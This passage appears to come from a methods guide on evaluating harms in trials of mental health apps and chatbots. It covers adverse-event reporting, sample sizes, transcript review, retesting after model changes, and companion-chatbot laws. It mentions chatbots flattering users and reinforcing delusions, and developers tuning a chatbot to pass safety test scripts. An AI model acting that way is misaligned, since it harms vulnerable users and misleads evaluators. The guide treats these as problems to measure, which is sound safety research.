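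A fairer way to estimate the effect of using a tool is to divide the average benefit of being offered it by the share of people who opened it. Suppose people offered an app end up 2 points higher on average than controls, but half of them never opened it. If the offer alone did nothing for those who never opened it, the other half gained an average of 4 points. This method requires that the control group had no access to the app. It also can't be used to estimate the effect of using the app for a month, because someone who quit after a week may still have gained or lost something from that week.

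### Whether people who use an app more improve more

Makers often report that their heaviest users improved most. Linardon, Torous and colleagues (2025), in *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps*, reviewed 28 randomised trials of apps for depression and anxiety and could pool 13 of them. People who used an app more tended to improve more, but the correlation was only 0.16 (interval 0.09 to 0.21). On this estimate, differences in use account for under 3% of the variation in improvement. Seven other studies reported no significant link but gave no figures. Counting those as zero lowered the correlation to 0.11.

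The 28 trials measured use in more than 40 ways, including logins, minutes, completed exercises and days since the last visit. Across all conditions, only 16 of the 89 links they tested between use and improvement were statistically significant, although all 16 associated more use with more improvement. The number of completed exercises had the clearest link, at 0.19. Only two of the trials involved a chatbot.

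Even the small correlation may not mean that use helps, since, as Linardon and colleagues point out, people who are benefiting may open the app more often. In the invented trial above, the correlation between staying and improving is 0.64 even though the app has no effect.

Studies without a control group have the same weakness. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 users of a mental health chatbot and found that greater engagement was associated with better outcomes. Depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations within ten weeks, yet the researchers classed 57% of participants as non-responding.

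### How quickly ordinary users stop

Outside trials, most people abandon mental health apps within days. In *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (2019), Baumel, Muench and colleagues examined independent usage data for 93 popular Android apps. In the typical app, 3.9% of new users opened it on day 15 and 3.3% on day 30. For breathing apps, the median share was zero by day 30. The data are from 2017 and 2018, before language-model chatbots, which may keep people longer.

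Adams and colleagues followed 655 new users of Medito, a free meditation app, in 2024. Half used it for 16 minutes or less in their first 30 days, and fewer than a fifth were still using it after 14 days. On average, they had intended to meditate for 419 minutes but meditated for 70. More distressed people used it slightly less, as in the invented trial, so the people who stay tend to be healthier.

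Use in trials can look very different from use among other users. In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot of a chatbot for mindfulness skills, participants used the chatbot on an average of 14 of 30 days, but that average covers only 14 people in a per-protocol sample. In a study by Van Swearingen and colleagues, participants used Ash on a median of 19 of 28 days, compared with 11 for a random sample of other users. Even that sample included only people who were still active in week four.

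A benefit found in a trial will probably shrink if customers stop much sooner than the participants did. Makers should publish the share of everyone who signed up who were still using the tool after 7, 30 and 90 days, both in the trial and after release. Days of use are a safer measure than minutes. Van Swearingen and colleagues' figures work out to roughly 65 minutes and 14 user messages per session, which suggests the clock often kept running while nobody was typing.

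### Heavy use as benefit or dependence

The usual worry with a meditation app is that people use it too little, but heavy use of a chatbot can also be a concern. Someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours a night may be getting a lot of help or may be losing touch with other people, and the usage log looks the same in both cases.

The two largest studies here found opposite relationships between use and wellbeing. Ash users who were active on more days had slightly better life satisfaction, relationships and sleep at week four, after adjusting for their starting levels. Van Swearingen and colleagues conclude that encouraging people to return regularly may help them. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash, and a third received a stipend from it. Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less and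 depended on the chatbot more.

Both studies' findings may hold for their own users. People chose Ash for support, whereas Fang and colleagues told their participants to chat for at least five minutes a day, often on set topics. But neither study randomised the amount of use. People who became lonelier during the month, for example after a break-up, may have used ChatGPT more as a result. Ash users who got worse may have left before week four.

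Fang and colleagues randomised people to use a chatbot by text or voice. Those given a voice designed to be emotionally engaging used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. The voice users were less lonely and less dependent at the end, but only in an analysis that adjusted for time spent. Because the voice changed how long people used the chatbot, that adjustment can reintroduce bias that randomisation had removed. An unadjusted comparison would show more directly how making a chatbot more engaging affects people.

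To distinguish benefit from dependence, researchers could randomise the amount of use, as Linardon and colleagues recommend. One group could have unlimited access, a second a daily limit of 15 minutes, and a third no chatbot. If long conversations help, the unlimited group should finish with the highest wellbeing and at least as much contact with other people. If they create dependence, that group should finish lonelier and score higher on the dependence questionnaire than the limited group. Participants who reach the limit must still have access to crisis contacts.

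At the end of a trial, researchers could also switch the tool off for two weeks for a random half of the users who agreed to this beforehand and are not at risk. If these users keep their gains, they have probably learned something that lasts. If their wellbeing falls to the control group's level, the tool was helping only while they had it, which may be acceptable if the maker discloses this. A fall below that level would suggest that some users had come to depend on the tool.

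## Recording harm during a trial

Linardon and colleagues found that only 55 of 171 mental health app trials reported adverse events, which are any unwanted occurrences during a trial, whether or not the app caused them. Trials with schizophrenia patients and trials of apps that track symptoms were more likely to report them.

Researchers who test self-help programs on young people also record harm poorly. Munir, Dallison and colleagues (2026), in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, reviewed 37 studies published from 2019 to 2024. In 12, the researchers described how they looked for adverse events, and in 8 they reported what they found. They did both in only 4 studies, 3 of which tested versions of a single app, Spark. The researchers who tested two chatbots, XiaoE and Stressbot, on a total of 520 participants did neither.

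### Why "none reported" does not mean "none occurred"

Researchers can truthfully write "no adverse events reported" without having asked participants about them. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Taher, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 23 studies of digital programs. Researchers asked participants about adverse events in 13 studies, noted only what participants volunteered in two, and collected no safety data in eight.

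The number of adverse events recorded in a trial can depend heavily on how researchers ask about them. In a Finnish trial, 1,001 patients with major depression played a therapeutic computer game called Meliora for 12 weeks. After each of the game's 28 levels, a box invited them to describe their experience and any adverse events. They could also email or phone the researchers, or fill in a form from the main menu. Lukka, Vesterinen and colleagues (2025), in *Patients prefer easy adverse event reporting*, counted 113 people who reported an event in the box, 41 who emailed, 11 who used the form and 4 who phoned. If the researchers had relied on phone calls alone, they might have published a rate of 0.4% instead of 14.8%, although some patients would probably have phoned if they had no easier option.

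Lukka and colleagues also cite a review of digital programs for psychosis. Of its 34 datasets, 16 contained no adverse events and the other 18 contained 593 among 1,600 participants. People with psychosis often have crises whatever program they use, so many of the 16 zeros probably reflect poor record-keeping.

Researchers may also record a harm without classifying it as an adverse event. Seven of the studies in Taher and colleagues' review reported no adverse events, but symptoms worsened in one of them, and a sleep program in another led to a sustained increase in symptoms of mania. Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, found trials that reported no adverse events but listed reasons for dropout that met the usual definition of adverse events, including serious ones.

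Some users blame themselves instead of the program. For *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2025), Taher, Stahl and colleagues interviewed 15 people who had used digital programs. A woman with postnatal depression said that when her program failed to help, she became irritable, overate and wondered what was wrong with her. She might well have answered "no" if a researcher had asked whether the program had caused any adverse events.

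### A plan written before recruitment

The research team should start by listing the events it will look for. Researchers usually call an event serious if it causes death, disability or a hospital stay, a definition that comes from drug trials. For *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, Taher, Bhanushali and colleagues (2024) asked 20 specialists how to adapt this definition for digital mental health programs. Almost all wanted to count any suicide attempt or increase in self-harm as serious, even without a hospital stay. They also wanted to include serious effects on mood, behaviour and daily functioning, and any harm that lasts more than six months.

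The team can find less obvious harms by going through the tool one exercise at a time and asking how each could hurt someone. Munir and colleagues describe a wellbeing app that asked young people to name three people who support them. At least one user felt worse because she could not think of three. This review will still miss some harms, so participants also need an open question with space to write.

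Then the team has to ask everyone in both groups on the same dates. In an eight-week trial, a short weekly check and a longer questionnaire in weeks four and eight would be reasonable, with another at follow-up. Asking more often can do harm, because people with depression can find it upsetting to rate their mood every day. *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment* (Astill Wright, Monk-Cunliffe and colleagues, 2025) pooled the few studies of repeated mood questions that gave figures and found that about 2% of participants felt worse. If both groups answer the same questions, this effect should be similar in each, and the team will not mistake it for an effect of the tool.

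Researchers can tell who has reliably deteriorated from the symptom scores the trial collects anyway, and they have to publish the count for each group. Vazzaz, Matcham and colleagues (2026), in *USleep*, did this in a trial of bedtime stories, sleep sounds and relaxation exercises in a wellbeing app. Sleep deteriorated in 9 of the 310 people who had the sleep recordings and completed the final questionnaire, and in 1 of 98 who had other content from the same app. The rate was nearly three times as high with the recordings, but with only ten cases this could easily be due to chance. The researchers describe the recordings as safe, which is likely for a bedtime story, but a trial of this size can't establish it.

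Someone also has to ask people who leave the trial whether they stopped because they felt better, felt worse, got bored or had no time. A short message can come first, followed by a phone call if they don't reply. People who stop using the tool but stay in the trial need the same questions. The caller should not work for the tool's maker, since users may be too polite to tell a company that its product upset them.

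#### Who decides what the tool caused

Researchers tend to believe in the tool they are testing, so somebody who doesn't know which group a participant was in should judge the cause of each adverse event. Gómez Bergin and colleagues recommend that a blinded committee do this, at least for serious events. In their experience, it helps to know when the event began, whether the participant had had the same problem before, and what the participant thinks caused it.

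A participant's opinion can change whether an event is judged to be related to the tool. In a trial of an app for people with schizophrenia, described in Taher and colleagues' 2023 review, a participant was briefly admitted to hospital with a physical complaint. The admission seemed unrelated to the app, but the participant attributed it partly to feeling overwhelmed after installing the app.

Blinding the committee is difficult when the case notes mention a chatbot. Staff can replace "the chatbot" with "the program" before the committee sees the notes, which works if the control group also has a program. If the control group has usual care, the committee will often guess correctly which group a participant is in. The comparison between groups should therefore include every event, whatever the committee thought of its cause. If 40 people in the chatbot group and 20 in an equally large control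 group begin having panic attacks, the chatbot is the most likely explanation, even if the committee judged each attack unrelated to it.

#### When to stop

An independent board, for example a clinician, a statistician and someone who has had mental health problems, should see each group's results while the trial is running. The trial team should write the stopping rules before anyone joins, so that the board does not have to decide under pressure whether three hospital admissions are too many. Vazzaz and colleagues set no stopping rules, which is understandable for sleep sounds but would be hard to defend for a chatbot that invites people to talk about their distress.

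A simple rule is that the trial pauses after any death or suicide attempt that the committee thinks the tool may have contributed to, and the board reads the whole conversation before deciding whether to restart.

The trial plan should include a numerical rule for pausing if too many people deteriorate. Suppose that 260 people in each group have finished, and that about 8% of them, or 21 per group, would deteriorate if the tool made no difference. The team could agree to pause if the tool group has at least 11 more cases than the control group. If the tool is harmless, chance would trigger this rule less than 5% of the time. If the tool doubles the rate of deterioration, the rule would trigger about nine times in ten. Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely, so the plan should also fix the number of checks. A false alarm delays the trial by a few weeks, but missing a harm can be much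 worse, so the rule for stopping for harm should be easier to meet than any rule for stopping early for benefit.

### Asking about harm with a questionnaire

The Negative Effects Questionnaire lists 32 unwanted events, such as more stress, unpleasant memories or shame in front of others. For each one, participants mark whether it happened, rate from 0 to 4 how badly it affected them, and mark whether they attribute it to the treatment or to other circumstances. *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments* describes its development with 653 people recruited through a phone-based self-help program for social anxiety and through the media. More than a third of them had experienced unpleasant memories, stress or anxiety.

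The answers fell into six groups, which the developers called symptoms, quality, dependency, stigma, hopelessness and failure. The last two would have covered the experience of the woman who wondered what was wrong with her. Questionnaires that measure only symptoms could miss this, because someone can feel like a failure without scoring higher for depression.

The questionnaire needs changes before a chatbot trial can use it. One item quoted in *Internet-Administered Emotional Awareness and Expression Therapy for Somatic Symptom Disorder* asks about dependency on "my therapist", which a chatbot user could read in several ways. People in a usual-care control group also can't sensibly rate the quality of a treatment they never had. The simplest solution is to ask all participants about events that could happen to anyone, such as poor sleep or hopelessness, and to give the items about the treatment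 only to those who received it. *Side effects of the metacognitive training for depression* also let patients attribute an event to another therapy, which is useful when participants may be seeing a therapist too.

A single question is easier to ask but misses more harm. Vazzaz and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that they had experienced "lasting bad effects" from the app. Twelve agreed, 10 of 246 with the sleep recordings and 2 of 89 with the other content. Someone who had a terrible two weeks and then recovered could truthfully disagree, so the question can't measure brief harm.

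### Whether brief worsening counts as harm

Some therapies are expected to cause distress at first. Someone who fears crowds may have to stand in one, and her anxiety will rise before it falls. On the specialist panel, 89% agreed that short-term distress of this kind is part of therapy and should not count as an adverse event. But 83% agreed that researchers should monitor it, because it can lead to lasting harm. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that make digital programs and would benefit from a narrower definition of adverse events.

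A Swedish trial in Taher and colleagues' 2023 review shows how the definition can hide a difference between groups. Its participants had body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. Mild adverse events were reported by 15 of the 47 people in an online CBT program with a therapist and 6 of the 47 in online supportive therapy. The odds of an event were 3.2 times as high in the CBT group (interval 1.1 to 9.2). The researchers found that people with adverse events responded to treatment as often as others, and concluded that the program was safe. Taher and colleagues object that the researchers had not noticed the difference between the groups.

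Both are partly right. Eleven of the 15 had recovered within three months, and two of the other four blamed their anxiety and poor sleep on the exercises in which they faced what they feared. A patient might accept that risk for a treatment that works, but she should know about it beforehand. The researchers could have published the difference and still recommended the program.

The case for ignoring brief distress is weaker when nobody is supporting the user. A therapist can tell a frightened patient that a bad week is normal and check on her the next week. Someone using an app alone may conclude that she is getting worse and delete it before reaching the part that helps. In 2025, Taher and colleagues interviewed someone who found that tracking her insomnia at first made it harder to sleep, but she kept going and the program eventually helped. Another person burst into tears in the second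 week of an eating disorder program because it felt pointless, and described it as ineffective.

Researchers can avoid arguing over what counts as harm by recording when each period of distress began and ended. A team might decide in advance that distress gone by the next weekly check is "brief" and that distress still present two weeks later is an adverse event, then publish both counts for both groups. *Schema therapy versus treatment as usual for outpatients with difficult-to-treat depression*, a trial protocol, uses a 20-item version of the Negative Effects Questionnaire at every measurement for the same reason. A maker who expects brief worsening also has to name the exercise that should cause it, because "part of therapy" does not adequately explain why users feel worse after ordinary conversation.

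### Harms that chatbots add

Chatbots write new text for each user, so chatbot trials should look for five kinds of event in addition to the usual ones.

| Event | What to count | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply | The chatbot encourages self-harm, gives dangerous medical advice or belittles the user | Transcripts |
| Missed disclosure of risk | A user mentions suicide, violence or abuse, and the chatbot carries on without offering help | Transcripts, checked against questionnaires |
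| Reinforced false belief | The chatbot agrees with a belief that has lost touch with reality | All of a user's transcripts, plus an interview |
| Dependence | The user is distressed without the chatbot or can't control how much she uses it | Questionnaires during the trial and after access ends |
| Delay in seeking care | The user puts off or cancels an appointment because she has the chatbot | Questions to both groups about appointments |

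A harmful reply is a fault in the tool even if it injures no one. If a chatbot advises a man to stop taking his antidepressant and he ignores it, the trial has a harmful reply but no adverse event. Researchers should still count the reply, because the next user may follow the advice. Replies can also hurt without being dangerous. The woman with postnatal depression said that her program's chatbot made suggestions that did not fit her situation, and that she felt worse after trying to explain herself to it.

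Readers need written examples to judge whether a chatbot has reinforced a false belief. Suppose a user writes that his neighbours are sending him messages through the walls. "That sounds frightening" responds to how he feels, while "You're right to be suspicious of them" endorses the belief. The difference can be hard to see in a single reply, and a chatbot may move from acknowledging the feeling to endorsing the belief over several days.

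Dependence may pass once access ends. In an 81-person study of an online positive psychology course, described in Taher and colleagues' 2023 review, 8.1% of participants felt dependent on the program when it finished and none did at follow-up. In Vazzaz and colleagues' trial, one reported effect was relying on the app to get to sleep when it wasn't necessary. A chatbot that remembers the user and answers warmly could produce a stronger attachment than either program, so researchers should not assume it will fade as easily.

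Delay in seeking care is the easiest of the five harms to miss, because nothing visible happens. A woman with worsening depression might talk to a chatbot every night for three months and feel a little better after each conversation, when she would otherwise have seen her doctor in the second week. Researchers can ask both groups every month whether they considered getting help, whether they got it, and if not, why. If people in the control group see a doctor sooner than equally depressed people with the chatbot, the chatbot may be delaying care.

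### Reading the transcripts

Readers can't go through every conversation in a large trial. If 500 people have 20 conversations each, there are 10,000 transcripts. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take one person about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year.

A random sample alone is likely to miss rare faults. If 1 in 1,000 conversations contains a harmful reply, a trial with 10,000 conversations has about 10 harmful ones, and a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. Researchers should also use software to flag conversations that mention suicide, medication, violence or strange beliefs, and have people read all of those. They should read the last few conversations of everyone who had a serious event, deteriorated or stopped using the tool.

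The random sample is still necessary because it shows what the software misses. Suppose the software flags 200 of 10,000 conversations. Readers find harmful replies in 8 of the 200, and none in a random sample of 600 from the other 9,800. The rate of harmful conversations among the 9,800 could still be about 0.5%, or 49 conversations, so the software may have caught only 8 of 57. To show that it missed no more than about 10, readers would have to read nearly 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no harmful replies.

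The sample should include conversations from every participant, or a few heavy users would dominate it. Reviewers should read some participants' conversations in full and in order, because dependence and false beliefs build up over weeks. Two reviewers should read each conversation separately and record how often they disagree. If they disagree on a third of the harmful replies, the definition of harm needs more work before anyone publishes a harm rate.

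Participants have to agree to all of this beforehand. Some will write less openly if they know a stranger may read their conversations, so suicide and abuse may come up less often in the trial than in the released app.

### When monitoring becomes support

If staff read conversations on the day people write them, they can phone someone who is in danger. They should do so, because it would be unethical to watch a participant plan a suicide to see how the chatbot responds. But, as in the trials of apps for suicidal people, the safety results then apply only to a tool that staff monitor.

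Suppose staff in a trial phone 12 of 500 users after reading worrying messages, and none of the 500 comes to serious harm. The maker can truthfully publish "no serious adverse events". But if 100,000 customers then use the tool without human support, about 2,400 would need a call at the same rate and not get one.

A maker can deal with this honestly by releasing the tool with the same monitoring it had in the trial. If that is too expensive, the maker can count every staff intervention as an event and publish the total, along with whether the chatbot had already directed each person to help. For example, if staff intervened with 12 people, buyers could see that the chatbot had given crisis contacts to 10 of them and missed the danger in the other 2. The maker could then run another trial in people at lower risk, with staff stepping in only after an automatic alert, which is closer to how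 the released app would work.

Staff also have to offer the same help to the control group. If a high score on the weekly questionnaire leads to a phone call, it should do so in both groups, or the chatbot group will get more human care. Transcripts create another imbalance, because they reveal suicidal thoughts that might go unrecorded in the control group. Researchers should therefore compare only events they looked for in the same way in both groups, and report findings from transcripts separately.

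### What to publish

CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting randomised trials, has an extension for harms. Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023), in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, revised 13 items of the 2004 version and added three. Under the revised items, researchers should:

- report harms as well as benefits in the summary;
- define the harms they planned to measure, and explain how and when they measured them;
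- explain how they found and selected any harms that they had not planned to measure;
- state who was unaware of the participants' groups;
- describe the statistics they used to compare the groups.

Researchers in other fields often fall short of this. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* found that only 3 of 8 trials adequately defined their outcomes for both benefits and harms in advance. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty*, a review of trials of cosmetic nose surgery, found that 14 of 58 did so. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has since updated the main guideline, so a trial team should check both.

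Papers should give the number of people affected as well as the number of events. In a trial of an online program for people who had recently been through a traumatic event, Taher and colleagues' 2023 review lists 63 adverse events in the program group and 35 on the waiting list. These events affected 16 of 51 people in the program group and 11 of 51 on the waiting list, a difference that could be due to chance, although the event counts alone would suggest nearly twice as much harm in the program group.

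### How many people it takes to find harm

If a trial records no serious events among 100 users, researchers still can't confidently rule out a true rate of up to about 3%. At a rate of 3%, each user would have a 97% chance of avoiding harm, and the chance that all 100 avoided it would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. For any trial with no events, dividing 3 by the number of users gives the approximate limit. With 1,000 users the limit is 0.3%, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 users.

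This assumes that the researchers would have noticed every event. If their methods catch only half, the limit for 100 users rises to 6%.

Comparing deterioration between two groups takes many more people than measuring an average benefit. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the standard formula, with the same 5% threshold and 80% power used for benefit, is:

people per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

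The pooled trials of unguided programs for depression found rates of 5.8% and 9.1%. With these rates, the numerator is 7.84 × (0.0546 + 0.0827) = 1.077 and the denominator is 0.033² = 0.00109. A trial would therefore need about 990 people per group, or 1,320 to allow for a quarter dropping out.

| What the trial should detect | Rates compared | People finishing, per group |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration doubles | 18.2% and 9.1% | 220 |
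| Deterioration falls as it did with older programs | 5.8% and 9.1% | 990 |
| Deterioration rises by the same amount | 12.4% and 9.1% | 1,380 |
| Self-harm rises as it did in the SPOT trial | 3.9% and 3.1% | 7,900 |

A trial with 392 people per group, enough to detect a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, could therefore detect a chatbot that doubled the rate of deterioration. It would have only a 42% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5.8% and 9.1%. If 9.1% of both groups deteriorated, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about 4 percentage points lower with the chatbot to 4 points higher. The maker could then claim that the tool probably doesn't cause deterioration in more than 4 extra users in every 100, but that could still be 4,000 people among 100,000 customers.

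Combining self-harm, hospital admissions and emergency visits into one measure gives a trial more events to analyse, but routine admissions could hide a rise in self-harm. Researchers should publish each count separately even if they test only the total. Most makers cannot run a trial large enough to detect a small rise in self-harm, so they can find such a rise only by continuing to count these events after release.

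## Monitoring harm after release and after the model changes

A trial of several hundred people will probably miss rare harms, and people whom researchers screened out may use the released app. The app's replies may also change, because companies replace their language models every few months, and a maker that builds on another company's model may not control when this happens. The maker therefore has to keep looking for harm after release, and much of that work needs a comparison group, as the trial did.

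### How much a new version can change

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares two versions of GPT-5, released less than three months apart, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. Software graded whether the replies met OpenAI's guidelines.

| Topic of the conversations | Earlier GPT-5 | Later GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
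| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

Both versions had the same name, so a buyer who saw only "GPT-5" in a trial report could not tell which one the participants had used. The gaps overstate the difference in everyday use, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. But OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory replies fell by 65% to 80% in real use, so a safety result for the earlier version would be a poor guide to the later one.

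A newer or more capable model is not safer in every respect. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a test in which three late-2025 versions of the company's chatbot, Claude, continued older conversations, in some of which Claude may have been too agreeable. Haiku 4.5, the smallest, corrected course 37% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 10% for Opus 4.5, the most capable. Anthropic thinks this is because it trained Haiku to push back more, which some testers found excessive. A maker that switched from Haiku to Opus for better conversation could have ended up with a chatbot that was less likely to stop being too agreeable. Yet in conversations about suicide and self-harm that had already gone badly, Opus responded appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 73%, so a good score on one kind of harm is weak evidence about another.

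Anthropic ran its suicide and self-harm tests without the standing instructions that Claude normally receives. A self-help tool adds its own instructions and filters, so its maker has to test the finished product as well as read the model company's scores.

### When to repeat the tests

Evidence that a tool helps is most likely to hold for a new version if the model only presents a treatment that stays the same. A sleep app might use fixed rules to set each person's bedtime and a language model to explain them. Replacing the model would change the explanations but not the schedule. If the conversation itself is the treatment, replacing the model creates a new treatment. Evidence of safety carries over less well in both cases, because any model can write a harmful sentence.

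| Change | Scripted safety conversations | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions or filters | All of them, with the old and new versions side by side | Clinicians read the replies that changed most |
| New model | All of them, several times each, including long ones | A randomised comparison of the old and new versions among users |
| Memory of past conversations | New ones that run over many simulated days | Memory switched on for a random half of users, with questions about dependence and time spent with other people |
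| New user group, such as teenagers | New ones written with clinicians and people from that group | A new trial in that group, with a control group |

In a scripted conversation, a tester or another language model plays a distressed user. Anthropic's tests include messages from people in clear danger, ambiguous messages, and harmless ones that might sound alarming, such as questions about suicide prevention research. Without the harmless messages, a chatbot could pass every test by always replying with a crisis number.

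A new version that handles 300 scripts without a fault could still fail on about 1% of similar conversations. Detecting a rise in failures from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 conversations with each version. Software can run that many conversations overnight, but grading them is harder. In OpenAI's tests, clinicians agreed with one another about only 71% to 77% of replies, so the same people should grade both versions without knowing which is which. The maker should also withhold some scripts from its developers, who might otherwise tune the chatbot to pass them.

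If a maker compares each new version only with the previous one, small losses can add up. If it accepts any version that is no more than 0.3 PHQ-9 points worse than the last, the whole 0.9-point benefit of a typical unguided program could be gone after three changes. Showing that a version meets this limit would take about 4,360 people per group, which only a large company could manage. Repeating the comparison with usual care every year or two, and sooner if the conversation is the treatment, is more practical. Until then, advertisements should state that the evidence comes from an earlier version.

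### Why raw counts mislead

In the pooled depression trials, 5.8% of people using unguided programs deteriorated, compared with 9.1% of the control groups. At those rates, 58,000 of a million users would get worse, but about 91,000 of the same million might have got worse without the program.

The comparison with usual care is less certain. If 91,000 people would deteriorate with usual care, the pooled trials' interval means that between 49,000 and 102,000 could deteriorate with the program added. The maker of a new chatbot needs its own control group rather than relying on the 9.1% figure.

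Developers' published figures have the same problem. OpenAI estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The news site Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, this amounts to 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The groups overlap, so their sum would count some people more than once.

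These are counts of people who showed signs of distress, many of whom would have been distressed anyway. The weekly figures also don't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same people appear every week, the yearly share for suicidal planning is still 0.15%, but if different people appear each week, it is nearly 8%.

The published figures also depend on the software that detects warning signs. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are planning suicide, and the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. It flags about 2,350 people, more than two in five of them wrongly. If the maker then adjusts the software to catch 70% and wrongly flag 1 in 2,000, it flags about 1,550, so the published rate drops by a third even though users are no safer. OpenAI warns that it may have to revise its estimates as its methods improve.

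Even an accurate rate of conversations about suicide can rise because people may write about it more often to a chatbot that responds well. A maker should therefore publish the share of these conversations in which the chatbot responded badly, along with the number of users and the model version.

### Keeping a comparison group after release

The simplest way to keep a comparison group is *staggered access*, in which a maker releases a new version to randomly chosen users first and to everyone else some weeks later. In the meantime, both groups answer the same short questionnaire. People who are waiting still have the old version, which avoids the distortions of a waiting list that would arise if a completely new tool were staggered. A maker can begin with 1% of users and continue only if the new version causes no more serious harm than the old.

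The maker of an app with a million users can detect small increases in harm that most trials are too small to find. Detecting a rise in deterioration from 5.8% to 6.8%, for example, requires about 9,250 people in each group to answer the final questionnaire. If only one in five answers, the maker needs about 46,000 people per group, and people who got worse may be less likely to answer.

Makers can similarly randomise a single feature, such as memory, a voice or a daily reminder, by switching it on for a random half of users and comparing the halves. This isolates the effect of that feature, but it can't show whether the whole tool does more harm than having no tool. Crisis contacts shouldn't be tested this way, because everyone should have them.

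Linking users' data to their health records can reveal harms that users don't report, including deaths. The SPOT researchers used linked records to compare self-harm between groups. A maker could ask users for permission to link their records, then randomise only those who agree, so that willingness to share records does not differ between the groups. An outside organisation, such as a university, could link the records and give the maker only totals.

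Records can still mislead, because a chatbot that encourages people to see a doctor may raise the number of recorded problems, while a person who never seeks care leaves no record. Serious events are also rarer among ordinary users than among SPOT's high-risk patients. If 0.3% of users would harm themselves in a year, detecting a rise to 0.4% would take about 55,000 people per group.

### What press reports can establish

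News stories can reveal a harm before any of these designs do. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) used Google News to find stories that linked an individual's crisis to a chatbot. The search found 71 articles about 36 cases, published between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 described a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospital admission. These are counts of articles, so a death that many newspapers covered is counted many times.

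The evidence behind the stories was weak. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 articles, and police or medical documents in only one. Only 4 of the 71 articles mentioned another possible explanation. Of the 45 articles in which the researchers could code legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Families who sue give reporters documents and a clear story, so cases that reach court are likely to get more coverage than others.

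Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from the 36 cases, because the search looked only for harm and the number of users behind the cases is unknown. Some suicides will also follow chatbot use by coincidence. If 800 million chatbot users died by suicide at the worldwide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 a year, about 72,000 would die each year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would have talked to a chatbot in the week before their death. The small number of cases is not reassuring either, because a chatbot could contribute to hundreds of deaths that no reporter hears about.

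A single chat log, if authentic and complete, is enough to prove that a chatbot can write something dangerous, whatever caused the user's death. The maker should turn the log into a scripted conversation and test every version of the chatbot with it. Most articles that stated how long the person had used the chatbot described months of use, so the scripts should include long relationships.

Cases can also suggest what to study. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism, which they call provisional, in which a chatbot's flattery and false statements may combine with a user's own vulnerabilities to produce delusions. A trial that randomly assigned people to a more or less agreeable version of a chatbot could test the role of flattery, provided it monitored participants closely and excluded anyone at known risk of psychosis.

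### Who has to report incidents

Medical device manufacturers must report serious incidents without waiting for proof of the cause. In the United States, they normally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury to the FDA if their device may have caused or contributed to it. The EU's 2017 regulation allows 15 days for most serious incidents and 10 for a death, and Britain has had similar deadlines since June 2025. A wellness app is not a medical device, so these rules do not cover it, even if a user harms herself right after a conversation.

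American states have started to fill part of this gap. By September 2026, twelve had passed laws on "companion" chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services. At least eight more laws deal only with mental health chatbots. Among other things, they restrict chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health professionals.

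Many self-help chatbots could legally count as companion chatbots. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions such as customer service. Oregon's definition is narrower, since the software must be designed to simulate a relationship, remember the user, raise emotional topics unprompted and keep up a personal dialogue. A wellbeing app that opens with "How did you sleep after yesterday's argument?" might meet Oregon's definition.

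From July 2027, companies covered by the California law must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year, and describe their procedures. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires companies to post similar information on a public website by 31 December each year. The law firm Miller Nash notes in *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* that Washington also requires public posting.

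A referral count is a poor measure of safety. A chatbot that misses every suicidal user would have a count of zero, and one anxious user could trigger forty referrals. The California report may contain only the items that the law lists, and the number of users isn't one of them, so readers can't work out a rate. Neither law requires makers to report what happened to the people referred. A maker could fix much of this by separately publishing its user numbers and missed cases.

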